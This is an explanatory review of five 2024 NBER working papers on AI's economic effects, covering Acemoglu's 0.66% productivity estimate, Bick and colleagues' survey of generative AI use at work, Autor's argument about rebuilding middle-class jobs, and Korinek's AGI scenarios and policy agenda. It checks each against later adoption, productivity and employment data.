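# NBER working papers on AI in 2024: growth, adoption, jobs and the transition to AGI

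## What are the five papers, and what does a reader need to know first?

In 2024 the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organization, circulated five widely discussed papers on what artificial intelligence (AI) would do to the economy. They cover economic growth, the use of AI at work, the prospects for middle-class jobs, wages, and the problems that far more capable AI would create for governments. All five appeared within two years of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when economists had a few striking experiments but very little data from the wider economy.

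The NBER is a private nonprofit founded in 1920 and based in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It is mainly a network of more than 1,900 academic economists, and it posts roughly 25 working papers every Monday. A working paper is a study that its authors circulate for discussion before peer review, in which a journal asks other specialists to check the work. The NBER's board doesn't review the papers either, and the NBER forbids authors to make policy recommendations in them.

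### The five papers

In February, David Autor's *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024) examined whether AI could let workers without elite training do some of the expert work now done by doctors, lawyers and software engineers. In March, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) examined what happens to output and wages on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI able to perform every task that humans can. Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025 in its journal version), first circulated in May 2024, examined how much AI would add to productivity over ten years. In September, Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) examined how many Americans use generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, and how much time it saves them. The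 same month, Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) examined how economic policy would need to respond to AGI.

| Paper | NBER number | Circulated in 2024 | Kind of work | Later publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autor | 32140 | February | Essay | *Noema* magazine, 2024 |
| Korinek and Suh | 32255 | March | Theoretical model | None known |
| Acemoglu | 32487 | May | Calculation | *Economic Policy*, 2025 |
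| Bick and colleagues | 32966 | September | Survey | *Management Science* |
| Korinek | 32980 | September | Policy agenda | MIT Press conference volume, 2026 |

Autor wrote the essay for *Noema*, which published it the same month under the title *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* (2024). Korinek's policy paper began as a contribution to a conference of the Peterson Institute for International Economics and the International Monetary Fund. The Darden School of Business's page *Anton Korinek* lists it as a chapter of the conference book, Gourinchas, Obstfeld and Topalova's *Steering Structural Change* (2026), which MIT Press published in May 2026. The same page lists the model with Suh under working papers, where the newest entry is from September 2025.

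Only two of the five papers have been published in an academic journal. Authors can revise a working paper several times under the same number, and its figures may change. For example, according to the NBER's summary, *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), 39.4% of respondents in the first version of the survey had used generative AI. In the journal version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, the figure is 45% of working-age Americans.

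The five papers make different kinds of claims, which matters when comparing them. Acemoglu calculates a result from the fraction of tasks that AI affects and the average cost saving on each, so the result is only as good as those two inputs. Bick and colleagues' survey can be checked against other surveys, and they did this themselves by putting their questions into a second national survey in December 2024, which found very similar rates of use. Autor's thesis is harder to test because it is "not a forecast" but a claim about what is attainable, so a bad decade for the middle class would not refute it. Korinek and Suh's conclusions are conditional. Wages may rise forever if automation is slow enough, but they collapse if machines come to do everything. Korinek's agenda takes the arrival of AGI as given, "for the sake of clarity," and works through eight challenges that would follow, from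 inequality to global governance.

### A job as a bundle of tasks

Acemoglu, like Korinek and Suh, uses a task-based model. In such a model, output comes from many tasks, each done by either people or machines, and automation means that machines take over a task from people.

A receptionist at a dental practice might work 40 hours a week, with 10 spent on booking appointments and sending reminders, 8 on insurance claims, 6 on letters and records, and 16 on helping patients at the desk, some of whom are frightened or angry. If the practice installs an online booking system that does all the booking and reminders, those 10 hours of work have been automated. If it also buys a chatbot to draft the insurance claims, the receptionist still checks and sends them but finishes sooner, which economists call task complementarity. The hours at the desk don't change. Whether the practice still wants a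 receptionist for 40 hours depends on what other work there is to fill the time.

Korinek and Suh order the tasks in their model by complexity. As technology improves, machines can perform increasingly complex tasks.

Researchers often estimate how far AI will reach by starting with exposed tasks, which are those they judge AI able to do or speed up substantially, whether or not using it would be profitable. Tyna Eloundou and three co-authors drew up a widely used set of scores that rates each occupation by the share of its tasks that generative AI would substantially affect. Bick and colleagues found that these scores predicted actual use well, although managers used AI more than their scores implied, and office and administrative staff, such as receptionists, used it less. Exposure scores therefore give a reasonable first guess at who will use AI, but they are a poor substitute for surveying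 workers.

### Why automation can raise wages or lower them

Automation has two opposing effects on wages. The productivity effect pushes them up. When a machine does a task more cheaply, the product gets cheaper, customers buy more of it or spend the savings elsewhere, and employers need more people for the tasks that machines cannot do. The displacement effect holds wages down, because workers who used to do the task now compete for the tasks that remain.

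A little arithmetic shows how the two net out. The labor share is the part of national income that goes to workers, while the rest goes to the owners of capital (machines, buildings, software and so on). It follows that

average wage = labor share × output per worker.

Suppose output is $100,000 per worker and the labor share is 60%, so the average wage is $60,000. Automation then raises output to $110,000 per worker and cuts the labor share to 57%. The average wage rises to $62,700. Workers are better off, although capital's income per worker rises by much more, from $40,000 to $47,300. If the same technology had cut the labor share to 52%, the average wage would have fallen to $57,200 even though output rose by 10%.

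The effect of automation therefore depends heavily on how much better the machine is than the person it replaces. A machine that is only slightly cheaper takes the task away from the worker and adds almost nothing to output. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, called these "so-so technologies." Investment also matters, because more equipment in total makes the remaining human work more valuable. Korinek and Suh describe the path of wages as a race between automation and this accumulation of capital.

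New kinds of work can also help. Autor notes that nobody needed electricians before electricity. Yet the help may come late. Factories wiped out Britain's handloom weavers quite quickly after 1815, and according to Autor, working-class living standards did not begin to rise until five decades into the industrial era's productivity surge.

### Productivity and substitution

Output per worker can go up simply because each worker has more equipment. Total factor productivity (TFP) leaves that out: it is the output obtained from a given amount of labor and capital. Economists usually write

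Y = A × F(K, L),

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labor, F is the rule by which the two combine, and A is TFP. If the dental practice treats 100 patients a week and later, with the same staff, hours, chairs and computers, treats 103, its TFP has risen by 3%. If it treats 120 because it has a fifth more of everything, TFP has not moved. Acemoglu's headline estimate, a gain of no more than 0.66%, is a TFP figure for a whole decade. The labor and capital that produce 100 units at the start would, thanks to AI, produce at most 100.66 ten years on.

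The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If the elasticity is 0.5 and one task becomes 10% cheaper relative to another, producers use only about 5% more of it relative to the other. If the elasticity is one, they use about 10% more, and each task's share of spending stays the same. When the elasticity is below one, every task is hard to replace with more of the others.

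The consequences are large. In this example, a product needs two tasks that are equally important at the start, one done by machines and the other by people. Machines then do ten times as much of their task, while people do the same amount as before. The standard formula with a constant elasticity gives these results.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output, as a multiple of the old level | Share of income going to the people (50% before) |
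|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 91% |
| 1 | 3.2 | 50% |
| Infinite (either task will do) | 5.5 | 9% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, even an unlimited supply of the machines' task could at most double output, because the human task becomes the bottleneck. This limits growth but greatly benefits the people who do the human task, as long as machines cannot do it too.

### The early experiments

Putting numbers into such a model requires knowing how much time AI saves on a task. In 2024 economists relied heavily on three early studies, all of which Bick and colleagues cite as evidence that generative AI makes workers more productive.

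In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Sida Peng and three co-authors had 95 professional programmers write a simple web server as fast as they could. Roughly half, chosen at random, had GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as the programmer types. The Copilot group finished 55.8% faster, in about 71 minutes against 161 for the others. Korinek cites the result as a sign that AI already contributes to its own development, since the people who build AI systems are programmers too. One short, self-contained exercise is limited evidence for that claim, and three of the four authors worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft.

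Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang (2023) studied writing in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. They gave about 450 college-educated professionals writing tasks from their own line of work, such as press releases, short reports and delicate emails, and let a random half use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took about 40% less time. Graders from the same occupations, who did not know which texts had been written with ChatGPT's help, scored their work 18% higher.

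The third study, *Generative AI at Work* by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2023), followed some 5,000 customer service agents while their company phased in an assistant that suggested replies during chats with customers. Agents who had the assistant resolved about 14% more problems per hour. This gain is much smaller than in the other two studies, but it is probably a better guide to ordinary work because it comes from people doing their whole job over many months. However, the company chose who got the tool and when, rather than assigning it at random, so the comparison is less reliable than in a true experiment.

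In all three studies, the weaker or less experienced workers gained most. Novice and low-skilled customer service agents improved by about a third while the best agents hardly changed, and people who wrote poorly without ChatGPT closed part of the gap with better writers once they had it. Acemoglu disputes the conclusion many readers drew, that AI would reduce inequality. He shows in theory that AI can make low-skill workers better at certain tasks and still widen inequality if it creates no new tasks for them.

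A large time saving on one task can be a modest one for the whole job. If the chatbot cuts the 8 hours a week the dental receptionist spends on insurance claims by 40%, it frees 3.2 hours, or 8% of a 40-hour week, and some of that time will go to checking what the chatbot wrote.

The percentages also reflect the tools available at the time, and developers have since replaced the models behind all three. In September 2024, Korinek reported that the effective computing power used to train leading models, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, was growing about tenfold a year.

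## How much did Acemoglu expect AI to raise productivity, and does the estimate hold?

Acemoglu expected AI to raise US total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, and more probably by less than 0.53%. He expected GDP to rise by about 1% to 1.5%. US productivity figures up to late 2026 are consistent with his estimate, but they can't confirm an effect this small. The estimate depends most on the share of tasks for which businesses will find AI profitable, and he took a key part of that number from a study of one kind of AI.

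### Hulten's theorem

A result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978 turns savings on single tasks into a figure for the whole economy. For small changes,

TFP gain = GDP share of the affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks.

If bookkeeping makes up 2% of GDP and new software makes it 10% cheaper, the economy can produce what it did before with 0.2% fewer resources. Firms will also reorganize around cheaper bookkeeping, but shifting some labor or capital from one activity to another adds almost nothing to the gain, because in a competitive economy firms have already expanded each activity until a little more of it is worth just what it costs.

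The theorem assumes competitive markets and constant returns to scale, meaning that twice the inputs produce twice the output. It is also an approximation that becomes less accurate for large changes. When tasks are hard to substitute for one another, a task's share of total spending shrinks as it gets much cheaper, so further savings on it raise productivity less.

### How the calculation reaches 0.66%

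Acemoglu starts from the exposure scores by Eloundou and her co-authors, who had OpenAI's GPT-4 rate 19,265 work tasks by how much of each one AI could do. He counts a task as exposed only if AI could do more than half of it, and weights each occupation by its total wages. On this count, 20% of the economy's tasks are exposed. The scores allow for software that developers had yet to build with language models, so they cover more than ChatGPT could do in 2023.

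Many exposed tasks would still cost more to do with AI than without it. Acemoglu takes the profitable fraction from Svanberg and colleagues (2024), who estimated that businesses could profitably automate 23% of exposed tasks in computer vision (software that interprets images) within ten years. He applies this figure to exposed tasks of every kind, which leaves 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6% of the economy.

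Acemoglu estimates the saving in labor costs by averaging the results of two of the early experiments, 40% for Noy and Zhang's writing tasks and 14% for the customer service agents, which gives 27%. (Resolving 14% more problems an hour actually saves 12% of the time, but this hardly changes the average.) He leaves out the much larger gain in the programming experiment because that exercise was unusually well defined and GitHub Copilot had extensive training for it. Labor makes up only 53.5% of a task's cost in his data, so the saving on total cost is 0.27 × 0.535 = 14.4%.

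The last step is 0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66% over ten years. That is less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

Raising either of two inputs changes the estimate only a little. Including the programming experiment raises the average labor saving to 36% and the TFP gain to 0.89%. If the cost of computer vision falls by 10% a year, businesses could profitably automate 30% of exposed tasks, and the gain is again about 0.9%. Acemoglu doesn't combine the two changes, but together they would give about 1.2%. He regards even 0.66% as an upper bound, partly because fewer than 1.5% of US businesses had invested in AI in 2019 and firms tend to take years to reorganize around a new technology.

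### Easy tasks and hard tasks

Acemoglu's lower figure of 0.53% comes from his view that the experiments all tested tasks that AI learns easily. He calls a task easy if there is a reliable way to observe success and a simple link between action and outcome, as in boiling an egg or checking the identity of someone locked out of an account. Finding the cause of a persistent cough is harder because the answer depends on the patient's history and on many rare conditions, and there is no large, reliable record of correct diagnoses to learn from. An AI system must then learn from what doctors do, and without a clear measure of success it cannot identify the best doctors. He therefore expects it to perform at about the level of the average doctor.

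To split the 4,089 exposed tasks, a research assistant classified a sample of 500 by hand and an algorithm extended the pattern to the rest, partly by looking at verbs. "Transcribe" suggests an easy task and "diagnose" a hard one. By this method 73% of exposed work is easy. For hard tasks he assumes a labor saving of 7%, half the figure for the customer service agents. He has no measurement for this and admits that it is impossible to know. The calculation becomes

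3.3% of GDP × 14.4% + 1.3% of GDP × 3.7% = 0.53%.

The guess matters little. If AI saved nothing at all on hard tasks, the total would still be 0.48%.

### From productivity to GDP, and to welfare

GDP rises by more than TFP because higher productivity also makes more investment worthwhile. If capital grows in step with output, the GDP gain is the TFP gain divided by one minus capital's share of income, which Acemoglu puts at 43%. This makes the GDP gain 1.75 times the TFP gain, or 1.16%, falling to 0.93% after adjusting for hard tasks. The 2025 journal version keeps both TFP figures from the working paper's abstract, but it gives the lower GDP figure as 0.90% in the introduction and 0.93% later. If AI sets off as much investment as earlier automation did, the GDP gain is 1.4% to 1.56%. However, the extra investment comes out of consumption, so people benefit by less than the rise in GDP.

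Acemoglu started from the smaller response because businesses that use generative AI need little new equipment of their own. This left out spending by the companies that develop the models. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), documents a sharp rise in data center investment. Acemoglu's GDP range may therefore be too low even if his TFP estimate is right.

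GDP can also go up while people become worse off. Some of the new tasks that AI creates will be harmful, such as making deepfakes, manipulative advertising or malicious software, and these can still bring in revenue. Acemoglu illustrates this with a study by Bursztyn and colleagues (2023), who asked college students about TikTok and Instagram. On average, users would pay $53 a month to stay on the platforms as long as others did, but they would also pay $19 a month to get everyone in their network off them. He reads this as $19 of harm for every $53 of revenue, a ratio of 0.36. Applied to activities worth 2% of GDP, the ratio turns an apparent gain of 2% into a welfare loss of 0.72%. (One passage in the journal version has 0.072%, a misplaced decimal point.)

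This part of the paper is little more than an illustration, and Acemoglu calls the numbers "merely suggestive." Revenue at Alphabet, Google's parent company, makes up more than half of the 2%, and search advertising is not much like TikTok.

### The forecasts he disputes

Acemoglu was responding to much larger forecasts. Goldman Sachs (2023) predicted that AI would raise world GDP by 7% and add 1.5 percentage points a year to US productivity growth for ten years, which compounds to about 16%. The McKinsey Global Institute (2023) estimated that AI and other automation together would add 1.5 to 3.4 percentage points a year to GDP growth in advanced economies. McKinsey's range covers more technologies than Acemoglu's estimate, but even its lower end is roughly ten times his highest figure for GDP.

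In his framework, AI would raise output per worker by 16%, as Goldman Sachs predicts, only if businesses used it profitably for more than 60% of all work, rather than 4.6%. This assumes a cost saving of 14.4%.

### How weak are the inputs?

Acemoglu writes that extending the 23% from computer vision to everything else is "not an innocuous step," but says he had no other source. The figure is probably too low for language models, because a firm that wants software to inspect its products usually has to pay for cameras and a custom system, while an office can start using a chatbot with a subscription. In an article for Fortune (2024), he defended the 4.6% by arguing that AI could do little in construction or other physical work, or in jobs centered on social interaction, such as psychiatry, and that doctors would need far more reliable models than those available. The first two points mainly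 concern how many tasks are exposed to AI, and are little help in estimating how many of those would be profitable to automate. The slow spread of AI within firms is better evidence for him. Carollo and colleagues found in mid-2026 that adoption was growing rapidly but that most firms used AI lightly or not at all.

The 27% saving is also out of date. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), a translation experiment, argues that the same studies would show significantly larger gains with newer models. It assumes that better models improve other work in the same proportion as translation, though translators are among the workers most exposed to AI. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), which tested consulting, data analysis and management tasks, projects an average productivity gain of 175%, and a gain of about 20% for the whole economy over ten years.

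That result leaves out profitability. Including the 23% lowers it to 4.6%. The calculation also treats the 175% as a cost saving, but no cost saving can exceed 100%. A worker who does 2.75 times as much in an hour needs 64% less time per task. With both corrections, the gain is only 1.7%.

Better tools can't overturn Acemoglu's estimate by saving more time on the same tasks. If AI did the affected 4.6% of tasks with no labor cost, the formula would give a productivity gain of 0.046 × 0.535 = 2.5%. A much larger gain would require AI to spread to more of the economy, which better tools may bring about. Acemoglu expects the average saving to fall, because the tasks that AI takes on next will be harder than the ones in the experiments.

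Acemoglu's estimate also excludes useful new tasks, although he accepts that they mattered for electricity and the internet and could in principle add more than all the savings on existing tasks. He leaves them out because they are hard to measure, because the industry is more interested in automation and in making money from personal data, and because steering it elsewhere may take new institutions and regulations. These are reasonable grounds for expecting few such tasks soon, but he does estimate the effect of harmful new tasks, which are just as hard to measure. The comparison would have been fairer if he had done the same for useful ones.

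### Discoveries and measured output

Acemoglu also set aside AI's effect on science, because large-scale scientific advances "do not seem likely within the 10-year time frame." This already looks wrong as a forecast of what AI could discover. In October 2026, OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

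Mathematics meets only half of Acemoglu's definition of an easy task, since a computer can check a proof but no simple rule leads to one. He thought much the same of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. AI's success in mathematics is therefore limited evidence about how it will do in fields such as medicine, where it is much harder to tell whether an answer is right.

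A discovery such as a proof also raises measured productivity only when someone uses it to make a better or cheaper product. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but they consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years because the effects on GDP come with long delays. Their more reasonable baseline is 4–5% a year. That is still far more optimistic than Acemoglu, whose estimates imply that AI will add at most about 0.16 percentage points a year to GDP growth.

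Formal models differ on whether using AI in research would accelerate growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) discusses models with each result. One by Jones (2026) emphasizes "weak links" that may prevent growth from accelerating even when AI automates much of research. In another, growth can explode despite such bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

### The same formula with other inputs

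In 2024, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula as Acemoglu and got a productivity gain ten times as large. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator that lets readers choose their own inputs, shows both calculations side by side.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| GDP share of exposed tasks | 20% | 60% |
| Share of these that are profitable to automate | 23% | 50% |
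| Average labor cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labor share of costs | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

Most of the disagreement is about how far AI will spread. Aghion and Bunel estimate that businesses will use it profitably for 30% of the economy's work, while Acemoglu estimates 4.6%. This difference alone makes their productivity estimate 6.5 times as large as his. Hulten's approximation also becomes less reliable when changes are that large. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar formula for its scenarios, for which the MIT Stone Center lists TFP gains from 0.7% to 13.4% over only six years.

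### The US productivity figures

Output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. It grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter alone, according to preliminary bureau data reported in the Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Growth has averaged 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019.

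The improvement of 0.7 points a year is poor evidence for Aghion and Bunel's forecast, even though the two match. The 2.2% is an average over a period that began almost three years before ChatGPT's release, and it measures growth in output per hour rather than TFP.

AI's share of the improvement is disputed. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, prefers a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that adjusts for how hard people and machines are worked. It rose just 0.2% over the year, whereas the optimists he criticizes pointed to productivity growth at an annual rate of 1.8% in the last quarter of 2025. Carollo and colleagues also judge AI's effect on aggregate productivity to be small so far, and they attribute the recent pickup mainly to factors that predate the spread of generative AI. Both assessments came before the strong third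 quarter.

The aggregate figures are too rough to test Acemoglu's estimate directly. When the bureau published its third-quarter data, it also revised the second quarter's annual growth rate from 1.4% to 2.1%, a change ten times the yearly gain he expects from AI. Several years of fast growth with no other good explanation would count against his estimate, but slow growth would be consistent with both his estimate and no effect at all.

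Acemoglu has barely changed his numbers. In April 2026, he rejected predictions by Anthropic chief Dario Amodei and OpenAI chief Sam Altman of widespread automation within a few years (Hemmadi, 2026, *Any ‘huge productivity boom’ from AI will take longer than tech expects*). In June, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Acemoglu expected AI to profitably automate about 5% of tasks over the next decade, raising TFP by roughly 0.55% and GDP by 1% to 1.5%.

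In posts collected in October in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026), Acemoglu calls AI "potentially very important and transformative". He grants that current models have impressive capabilities, but suspects AI companies of building "distorted intelligence" rather than superintelligence. Transformative AI would be compatible with a TFP gain of 0.55% only if most of the transformation came after the next ten years or took forms that productivity statistics don't capture.

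## Who uses AI at work, and could it rebuild middle-class jobs?

By May 2026, 45% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs. Use is most common among managers, professionals and people who work with computers, and much rarer among the less educated workers whom Autor hoped it would help. He may still be right, but neither the surveys nor the early evidence on jobs gives his thesis much support.

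### The survey and its versions

Bick and colleagues added their questions to the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey that has run since 2020 and is modeled on the Current Population Survey, the monthly government survey behind the official unemployment rate. It had 5,014 respondents aged 18 to 64 in August 2024 and 5,329 in November. Because respondents came from a commercial panel rather than a random sample, the researchers set quotas for age, education, income and other traits, dropped people who rushed through, and weighted the remaining answers to match the government survey.

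People who join online panels may simply like technology more than others do. To check this, the authors compared their online panel with a Pew Research Center survey that drew its sample from postal addresses and included people without internet access. Pew found that 27% of adults under 65 had used ChatGPT, compared with 29% in the online panel. Pew had asked about six months earlier, so the panel doesn't seem to exaggerate use. It may even miss some, because the quarter of the panel who had never heard of generative AI were counted as non-users, though some of them may have used it inside other software.

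The headline figures depend on the version of the paper.

| Version | Period covered | Adults using generative AI | Workers using it for work at least weekly | Workers using it every workday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | August 2024 | 39.4% | 24.2% | 10.6% |
| February 2025 | August and November 2024 | 39.6% | 22.9% | 9.0% |
| October 2025 | Late 2024 | 45% | 27% | 10% |

The February 2025 version reported slightly lower weekly use because it added the November answers, which were lower. The later rise to 45% cannot reflect growth, since that figure still describes late 2024. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) reported that overall use had risen 10 percentage points in a year to 54.6%, which also implies a starting point of about 45%. Bick and colleagues had evidently recalculated the 2024 figures. Comparing the original 39% with 54.6%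 therefore overstates the growth by about half.

### The comparison with personal computers

In October 1984, three years after IBM released its PC, 25% of workers said in a government survey that they used a computer for their job. Two years after ChatGPT's release, 27% used generative AI for theirs. Bick and colleagues found that generative AI spread far faster outside work, where 34% of adults used it, compared with 5% for early PCs. Overall use of generative AI also grew faster than use of the internet had.

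This comparison is weak evidence of how useful AI is, because a PC was expensive in 1984 and anyone can try ChatGPT for free. The starting dates are also debatable, and the authors chose them partly by asking ChatGPT.

Early users of generative AI resembled early PC users in education. About 40% of workers with a bachelor's degree used generative AI at work in 2024, twice the rate among those without one, and the gap for PCs in 1984 was much the same. Use was highest in computer and mathematical jobs (43%), management (42%), and business and finance (41%). Men used AI more than women, whereas women had used PCs more than men because so many women were secretaries.

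Workers who used AI every day earned 40% more than non-users of similar age and education in the same occupation group and industry. The survey cannot show whether AI raised their pay or whether better-paid people adopted it first. Still, the difference is a discouraging early sign for hopes that AI will narrow pay gaps, because computers went on to widen them.

### Time saved, and what it means for Acemoglu

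In November 2024, surveyed users estimated how many more hours they would have needed to do the previous week's work without AI. The average saving was 5.4% of their working time, or about 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. Averaged over all workers, including non-users, it was 1.4% of hours. Workers used AI for between 1% and 5% of all work hours. The range is wide because people reported their use in brackets, such as 15 to 59 minutes a day.

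Acemoglu's inputs imply that AI will save about 1.2% of the wage bill after ten years (4.6% × 27%, a calculation he did not publish himself). In 2024, workers already reported saving 1.4% of hours, or 1.9% when hours are weighted by pay, which is more comparable to a share of the wage bill. Bick and colleagues convert these savings into a potential productivity gain of 1.1%, compared with Acemoglu's 0.66%.

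That does not refute him, because respondents had to guess how long their work would have taken without AI, and nobody timed them. The time saved may also add nothing to GDP. If a manager doesn't know that a report now takes two hours instead of three, for example, the employee can take the third hour off. Much of the early use was informal. According to Census Bureau data cited in the paper, only 5.4% of firms had adopted generative AI in February 2024. Carollo and colleagues found that most firms still made little or no use of it in mid-2026.

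Even so, if firms eventually turn even the time workers reported saving in 2024 into output, Acemoglu's upper bound will be too low.

### Who uses it in 2026

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that 62% of adults used AI overall in May 2026. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on the same survey, shows that nearly four in ten employed adults use AI for work in a given week. The share of work hours that AI assists and the share it saves have also risen steadily, according to the St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog. The average user's weekly hours with AI at work have been flat since late 2024, so the growth must come mainly from new users.

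Workers surveyed for the 2026 paper saw a list of the ten most important tasks in their occupation and reported which ones they performed, then which of those they used AI for. The paper describes the result as "widespread but shallow." In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers use AI, but in only one out of six do more than 70%. AI use does not exceed 70% for any single task.

| Occupation | Workers using generative AI, August 2025 to May 2026 |
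|---|---|
| Computer and information research scientists | 87.3% |
| Chief executives | 79.7% |
| Software developers | 78.8% |
| Janitors and building cleaners | 13.8% |
| Licensed practical and vocational nurses | 10.4% |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 7.6% |

Figures for single occupations are rough because each may be based on as few as 20 respondents. But the low figure for receptionists fits the authors' 2024 finding that clerical workers use AI less than exposure scores predict. A chatbot could draft insurance claims for a dental receptionist, but privacy rules may forbid it, or the receptionist may never have learned to use one. People with more freedom in how they do their jobs tend to use AI more than the scores predict.

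Executives are currently far more likely than practical nurses to use AI, but these gaps may close. Experienced users apply AI to more of their tasks, which suggests that people learn to use it on one task and then try it on others.

### Autor's argument

Autor starts from the idea that expertise earns higher pay when it is both necessary and scarce. Air traffic controllers and school crossing guards both prevent collisions, but in 2022 the controllers' median salary was $132,250 and the guards' was $33,380. Controllers earn more because their job takes years of training, while almost any adult can learn to be a crossing guard.

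In the industrial economy, many people without degrees earned a decent living as typists, bookkeepers, machinists and telephone operators, jobs that took expertise in following rules and using tools. Computers are extremely good at following rules, so they took over much of this work. They could not do work that depends on judgment, such as choosing a cancer treatment or writing a legal brief, because nobody could write down all the rules for it.

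Computers also made information easier to get, which made people who knew how to use it more valuable. Doctors, lawyers and managers could spend less time looking things up and more time making decisions, and their pay rose. Many workers who would once have had office or factory jobs moved into cleaning, food service and personal care, where the extra competition held down wages that were already low.

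Autor thinks AI could reverse this. It learns from examples rather than from written rules, so it can give advice where judgment is needed. With that help, people who have some relevant training could earn more by taking on part of the work now reserved for doctors, lawyers, software engineers and professors. Health care, legal help and education would also become cheaper.

Autor's best example predates AI. Nurse practitioners are registered nurses with a master's degree who can diagnose patients and prescribe drugs, which only doctors could once do. Their number nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000, and their median salary reached $125,900. Electronic records helped, but Autor mainly credits new training programs, certification and changes in the law, which nurses won despite opposition from the American Medical Association. The example shows that high-stakes work can move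 to a larger group. It is less encouraging about the middle class, because nurse practitioners' education and pay already put them near the top of it.

Autor argues that training matters because AI's advice can be dangerous to a novice. A video on replacing a fuse box is useful to someone who has worked with high voltage, but an amateur who follows it may start a fire. Experts can misuse AI too. Autor cites an experiment in which AI did not improve radiologists' diagnoses, although the AI was at least as accurate as nearly two-thirds of them. The radiologists often overrode the AI's confident predictions and followed its uncertain ones.

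His main evidence about AI itself is the three early experiments in which weaker workers gained most. They show novices catching up with colleagues in the same job. For his thesis to hold, a paralegal, for example, would also have to do some of a lawyer's work, and clients, courts and licensing boards would have to accept it.

### How a more productive worker can end up poorer

Acemoglu argues that AI can help low-skill workers and still widen inequality. The reason is easiest to see if low-skill and high-skill workers do different ranges of tasks.

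In this example with invented numbers, there are equal numbers of low-skill and high-skill workers, everyone earns $50,000, and the elasticity of substitution between low-skill and high-skill work is 0.5. AI then doubles what low-skill workers can produce. Customers don't want twice as much low-skill work without more high-skill work to accompany it, so the price of low-skill work falls by more than half. Low-skill pay drops to about $44,400, while high-skill pay rises to about $88,900. Total output grows by a third, and all of the gain goes to high-skill workers.

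If AI helps with only some low-skill tasks, workers finish those tasks faster and compete for the other tasks in their range, with a similar result. The outcome depends on the elasticity, and low-skill workers would gain more than other workers if it is above one.

Autor instead has in mind AI that moves the boundary between the ranges. If nurses take over some of what doctors do, they have more kinds of work to choose from, and their pay can rise relative to doctors'. So the two economists can agree on the theory and still disagree about which kind of AI is coming.

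Acemoglu also estimated how AI would affect different groups of workers. He expects it to increase inequality less than earlier automation did, because it affects demographic groups more evenly, but he finds no evidence that it will narrow wage gaps. Real wages would fall slightly for white, native-born women with little education, and the gap between capital and labor income would widen. These estimates rely on the same weak inputs as his productivity figure. They also leave out good new tasks, which he says could improve the outlook, especially if they went to low- and middle-paid workers.

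### Jobs and pay so far

The most worrying evidence concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. They found that since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations, after accounting for shocks that hit whole firms. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

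This is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of the early experiments, in which employers would hire more novices because AI helps them most. A firm can instead give the novices' work to AI and keep experienced staff to check it. Young people who never get a first job then miss the training that Autor's argument depends on.

However, exposure scores don't reliably show who uses AI, which weakens the evidence linking the job losses to it. Bick and colleagues especially criticize measures built from chatbot logs, which they say Brynjolfsson and co-authors have used in recent work. The software that sorts the conversations usually has no information about the user's occupation. The 13% figure is based mainly on Eloundou's scores, which avoid this problem but overstate clerical use.

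In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official data on pay and hours. Through 2024, chatbots had not measurably changed pay or hours in any of the occupations, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 1%. Users reported saving about 3% of their time, but very little of that led to higher pay. The two studies don't contradict each other, since an average for all workers can easily hide a drop in hiring of the youngest. But the Danish data show no sign of the higher pay that Autor hopes for, at least in the first two years.

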